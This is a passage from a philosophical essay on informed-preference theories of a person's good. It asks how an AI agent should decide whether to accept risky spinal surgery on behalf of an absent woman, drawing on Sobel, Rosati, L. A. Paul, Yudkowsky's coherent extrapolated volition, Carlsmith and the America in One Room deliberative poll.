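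Railton's version suits an agent better, because the agent acts for someone who will still lack full information afterwards. But it fails when the choice is risky, because the woman's fully informed self would know how this particular operation turns out. She would say yes if it was going to succeed and no if it wasn't. The agent could conclude only that there is an 80 per cent chance she would say yes, which repeats the surgeon's estimate and doesn't show how much risk she would accept.

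A case that the philosopher Frank Jackson described in 1991 makes the problem worse. A doctor has one drug that would partly relieve a patient's skin complaint. She also has two others, one that would cure him and one that would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Any sensible patient would take the first drug. An adviser who knew everything would know which drug was the cure, so she would never recommend the first one. For a risky choice, then, the agent has to imagine a version of the person who knows what each outcome is like but not which one will happen.

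### Too many lives for one mind

Even that self has to know what it is like to live with a numb leg, and the full theory requires her to know far more, because a person's good may depend on every life open to her. David Sobel asked in 1994 how anyone could acquire this knowledge. Reading about a life doesn't convey what living it is like, so the informed self would need something close to first-hand experience. But some lives can be experienced only by someone who hasn't experienced others. A woman who has lived through a dozen careers and religions can't find out what it is like to be a nun who has never doubted, because she would bring her doubts with her. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's conclusion that the limits the theory removes help to shape how people are able to value things.

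If she lives the lives one after another, her choice may also depend on their order. Life in a quiet village may feel peaceful after ten years in a city but dull to someone who has never left the village. Ten lives can come in more than 3.6 million orders, and the theory gives no reason to prefer any of them. Sobel considered wiping the person's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. She would then experience each life without being influenced by the earlier ones, but she would have to compare them using conflicting memories, and she might not weigh those sensibly. He also worried that someone with such a powerful mind might see the person's actual life much as a healthy person sees life after a severe brain injury, and want that life to end.

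Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks who would compare the possible lives. Someone who chooses between a religious life and a secular one, or between art and business, will come to value different things depending on the choice. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, contrasts this with choosing liquorice ice cream over peach, which leaves a person's tastes as they were. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

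Rosati also argues that the woman might have no reason to listen to such an adviser. The adviser needs empathy to understand how blunt remarks hurt a person's friends, but a person who has no empathy may not care what the adviser wants. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self would love it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are already part of what motivates her, so someone who wishes she were kinder has her own reason to listen to a kinder self. This reply is less helpful for someone who has no such wish.

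Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the adviser is hard to imagine but doesn't prove her impossible. He adds that both objections apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A theory could instead use what she would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing, and Rosati herself says that good conditions for judgement are being calm and aware of the available information. An agent can work with this lower standard. The woman doesn't need to have been a nun to compare two or three versions of her own life.

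However, the lower standard doesn't tell the agent how to present the information. J. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that people can represent the same facts in different ways, such as in words or pictures, and that each way may affect them differently. A film of spinal surgery and a table of its results could both be accurate and comply with Brandt's ban on loaded language, yet leave the woman with opposite views.

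### Values that change with the experience

L. A. Paul's argument also holds under the lower standard, because it needs only one unfamiliar outcome. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she assumes that people normally make big personal choices by imagining what each outcome would be like for them and giving it a value. They can't do this for an unfamiliar outcome, so the expected-utility formula would have no value for the numb leg. If the experience would also change the woman's values, she has to decide whether her present values or her later ones should count.

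In one of Paul's examples, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say they love it and would never go back, but perhaps becoming a vampire would make anyone say that.

The blank often matters less than it seems, because a decision may not need an exact value. Suppose the woman rates her present life at 70 and life without pain at 95, and let $u$ be the unknown value of the numb leg. The operation is then worth

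$$0.8\times 95+0.2\,u=76+0.2\,u$$

which beats 70 even if $u$ is zero. If she rates relief at only 80, the operation is worth $64+0.2u$, and expected utility favours it whenever $u$ is above 30. The agent then needs to know only whether she would put the numb leg above or below 30.

Other people's testimony may be enough to answer such a coarse question. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2015 that a person can learn from others that an experience would be good for her without learning what it is like. The woman may need such testimony about relief as well as the numb leg.

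Testimony is weaker evidence once values have changed. People who rate their lives with a numb leg at 60 may be using values they acquired after the leg went numb. The same possibility makes patients' ratings of their illnesses harder to interpret. Harman argued in 2009 that later satisfaction can be a poor reason for a choice. Parents who could cure their baby's deafness may correctly predict that, if they don't, they will one day be glad, because they will love the person their child has become, but that doesn't justify leaving the child deaf. Similarly, the woman's future contentment would be evidence that a numb leg is bearable, but the agent can't treat it as her permission to run the risk.

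Paul proposes that people choose for or against discovery itself. They can ask whether they want to find out what a new life is like and who they would become, rather than guess how much they would enjoy it. This is a believable reason to have a child or move to another continent, but a much worse basis for deciding about surgery, since few people would be much consoled by learning what numbness is like. The wish to discover something new also favours the operation about equally whether the chance of success is 60 or 80 per cent, so it can't help a person judge whether the odds are good enough.

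### Fred and the two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes giving an extremely powerful AI a goal based on what people would want if they were better informed. It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but his helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would grant his request but not get him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses the term "volition" for what Fred would ask for if he knew more.

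The helper barely has to extrapolate here. The helper would have to extrapolate much further to ask what code a friendly AI should have if Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and slight differences in his history would lead him to write different programs. Still, some of his wishes already apply. He wouldn't want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

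Yudkowsky wants the AI to act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Knowing more would let someone choose the box that holds the diamond they want, and thinking faster would let them see a simpler way to reach a banana. Yudkowsky illustrates the third condition with Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he is protecting other people, but he is acting out of hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of his volition. The fourth condition, growing up together, is included because people form their values among other people.

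The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and agreement isn't a simple majority. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. An agent with one principal can skip this step, but it still has to judge how far to trust its extrapolation, for which Yudkowsky offers rough measures:

- Spread is uncertainty about what the person would want, such as a 30 per cent chance that she will want a banana tomorrow.
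- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone might refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

If the woman would agree that she wants to keep driving as soon as the agent mentioned it, that wish is a short distance from her current views. A view she would reach only after a year among former patients is further away. At a long distance, she would not be able to understand her own volition.

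All three should weaken the case for acting on a predicted yes much faster than the case for respecting a predicted no. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody can understand today. Yudkowsky thinks this is no reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

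Under this rule, the agent would keep the offer of the hospital slot open if it could and decline it otherwise. Like Buchak's cautious default, the rule has the weakness that refusing also harms the woman, by leaving her in pain for years. Yudkowsky wrote it for a machine that might remake the world, and for such a machine doing nothing is usually the safer mistake.

He expects much more restraint from people. Someone helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at these predictions and too inclined to run each other's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to the friend. An agent that has talked to its principal about surgery only once is in the helper's position. If she understands the odds and refuses, the agent shouldn't overrule her, even if it predicts that a wiser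 version of her would accept.

### Informed selves that disagree

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that there is a single, already settled answer to what a person would want if fully informed. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in a fixed place in its program. Engineers can give the robot more knowledge and then check that the goal is unchanged. This check isn't possible for people, who have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions that the informed self is supposed to turn into a consistent set of values. If two ways of informing a person produce different values, there is no separate record of which set was really hers.

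Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It admits that the patterns probably aren't conscious, compares them to happiness and abstract jazz, and warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. He can't tell whether this self has seen something precious or come to value the wrong thing.

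The same can happen with a book. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists, who then believe they have seen the truth. An altruist who hears this may regard the novel as brainwashing. But if full information includes reading it, her informed self is an egoist and approves of the change.

Someone has to decide, then, which procedure produces the authoritative version of the person. Carlsmith considers choosing one without regard to the person's own attitudes, and thinks full information is the strongest candidate. But facts don't determine what anyone should want for its own sake, so a person torn between two such wants may still be torn when she knows everything. The procedure could instead follow her present views about how to reflect, but she may have conflicting views or none, and her views could be wrong. Asking her informed self to choose the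 procedure is circular, because the procedure determines which informed self answers. That self's approval is also weak evidence for the procedure, since a person brainwashed into loving paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

Other philosophers and AI researchers have suggested a moral parliament, in which many informed selves argue and vote. This addresses Sobel and Rosati's worry about fitting every life into one mind, but somebody still has to choose the members and the voting rule.

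Improving a person in small steps, each approved by the version before, seems safer. The woman might first sleep, then hear the odds, and then decide whether to meet former patients. Carlsmith regards this as a reasonable approach, but a series of acceptable steps can still end badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's example of a man who wears a device with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can turn it up one setting and receive $10,000. Each increase hurts only negligibly more, but he can never turn the dial back. Every step looks worth taking, yet by the end he could have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to zero. A person who changes her values by small approved steps could likewise end up with values she would have rejected at the start.

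Carlsmith allows that different procedures may converge, though nobody knows how often they would. Even if they don't converge, they may agree about a lot. He is confident, for instance, that hardly any plausible version of him would devote himself to eating bricks. Where the procedures disagree, he thinks a person has to choose which to trust, and that in choosing she partly creates her values instead of discovering them.

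Suppose the woman would accept the operation if she met happy patients before she saw a film of the surgery, and refuse it if she saw the film first. If she would stand by whichever answer she reached, her informed preference doesn't settle whether to operate, and a better model of her wouldn't either. The agent can rely on whatever both versions of her would want, which probably includes time to think, but it has to leave the rest to her.

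### Being a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, more radically, that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all, even for a single person. They think people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a system that keeps only the preferences discards what they were based on. If the woman refuses surgery because she would have to give up driving, she might change her answer if she could have a car with hand controls. An agent that had recorded only her refusal couldn't infer this.

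Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a single scale can hide values that a person has never compared. One alternative they mention is to represent utilities as intervals. Suppose the woman rates her present life at 65 to 85 and the operation at 72 to 84. Neither is clearly better. A learner that used the midpoints, 75 and 78, would choose surgery based on a comparison she hasn't made. They argue that rationality doesn't require her to make it, and that expected utility theory doesn't explain which preferences are acceptable.

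Removing someone's mistakes while keeping her values also requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and her behaviour alone can't supply them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that even a learner that favours simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones when it infers what people want from what they do. One such explanation is that a person wants the opposite of everything she chooses and always fails to get it.

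Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards suited to a system's role. A narrow tool should meet the standards for its task, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate those standards. This approach handles the hospital's call fairly well. A good human assistant would know, without a theory of the informed self, not to consent to spinal surgery for her employer after one vague conversation. She would ask the hospital to wait while she got a message to the plane.

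The role gives less guidance if the hospital refuses to wait. Accepting and declining are both serious acts in that case, and a good assistant would ask herself what the woman would want. The patient, the hospital and the developer may also disagree about how much an assistant should decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a strong case that a preference shouldn't automatically determine what the agent does, but the agent still needs to learn about preferences to do its job well.

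### A weekend in Dallas

Political scientists have tried to observe informed judgements by creating some of the missing conditions. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, study an issue together and then answer again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large deliberative poll called America in One Room. It brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, and all but three finished. A control group of 844 answered the same questions over the same period, without the materials or the discussions.

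The participants received printed briefings and short videos on 47 policy proposals about the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. Experts with opposing views had checked the briefings, which gave the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. In 90-minute sessions, the participants talked in moderated groups of about 13 and put questions to panels of experts. They rated every proposal from 0 to 10 before and after. The organisers didn't ask them to reach a consensus and kept the ratings confidential, which reduced the pressure to agree.

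Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 of the proposals, with at least 15 per cent of each party at opposite ends of the scale. By Sunday, the parties' average ratings had moved significantly closer on 20 of them. Some changes reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group's views hardly changed. NORC, the research organisation that recruited the sample, reports on its page *America in One Room* that Democrats' positive feelings towards Republicans rose by 13 points, and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14.

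Most of the change in policy views didn't last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from liberal to conservative. By July 2020, ten months after the weekend, participants had moved much of the way back to their earlier scores, and the effect relative to the control group seemed to have disappeared. Yet shortly before that year's election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, while the control group favoured him by 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement. They didn't repeat the policy questions that autumn, so we can't tell from the voting figures whether participants had returned to the views they held in Dallas.

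Information may not have caused the original change. The weekend also gave people new company and a break from their usual news, and the comparison with the control group measures the combined effect. When earlier deliberative polls separated the parts, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. People may absorb facts through discussion, in which case the Sunday answers were better informed. Or they may have softened towards opponents they had just had dinner with, which is a different kind of influence. The woman's agent should therefore not expect much from a brochure and be careful about whom it invites her to talk to.

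The reversal is even harder to interpret. The Sunday answers are closer to people's informed preferences if they had forgotten the arguments by July, but the July answers are closer if being at the hotel had briefly made them more agreeable than they usually are. Fishkin and colleagues don't think this matters for public consultation, where a government wants to know what people conclude while the arguments are fresh, but it does matter to someone who will have to live with the result of an operation. When there is time, the agent could ask the woman for her decision after a long talk with former patients and again after a month at home. If she has changed her mind, it could remind her of the reasons she gave the first time. If they persuade her again, she had probably forgotten them, but if she remembers them well and they no longer persuade her, the agent has no good reason to prefer her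 earlier answer.
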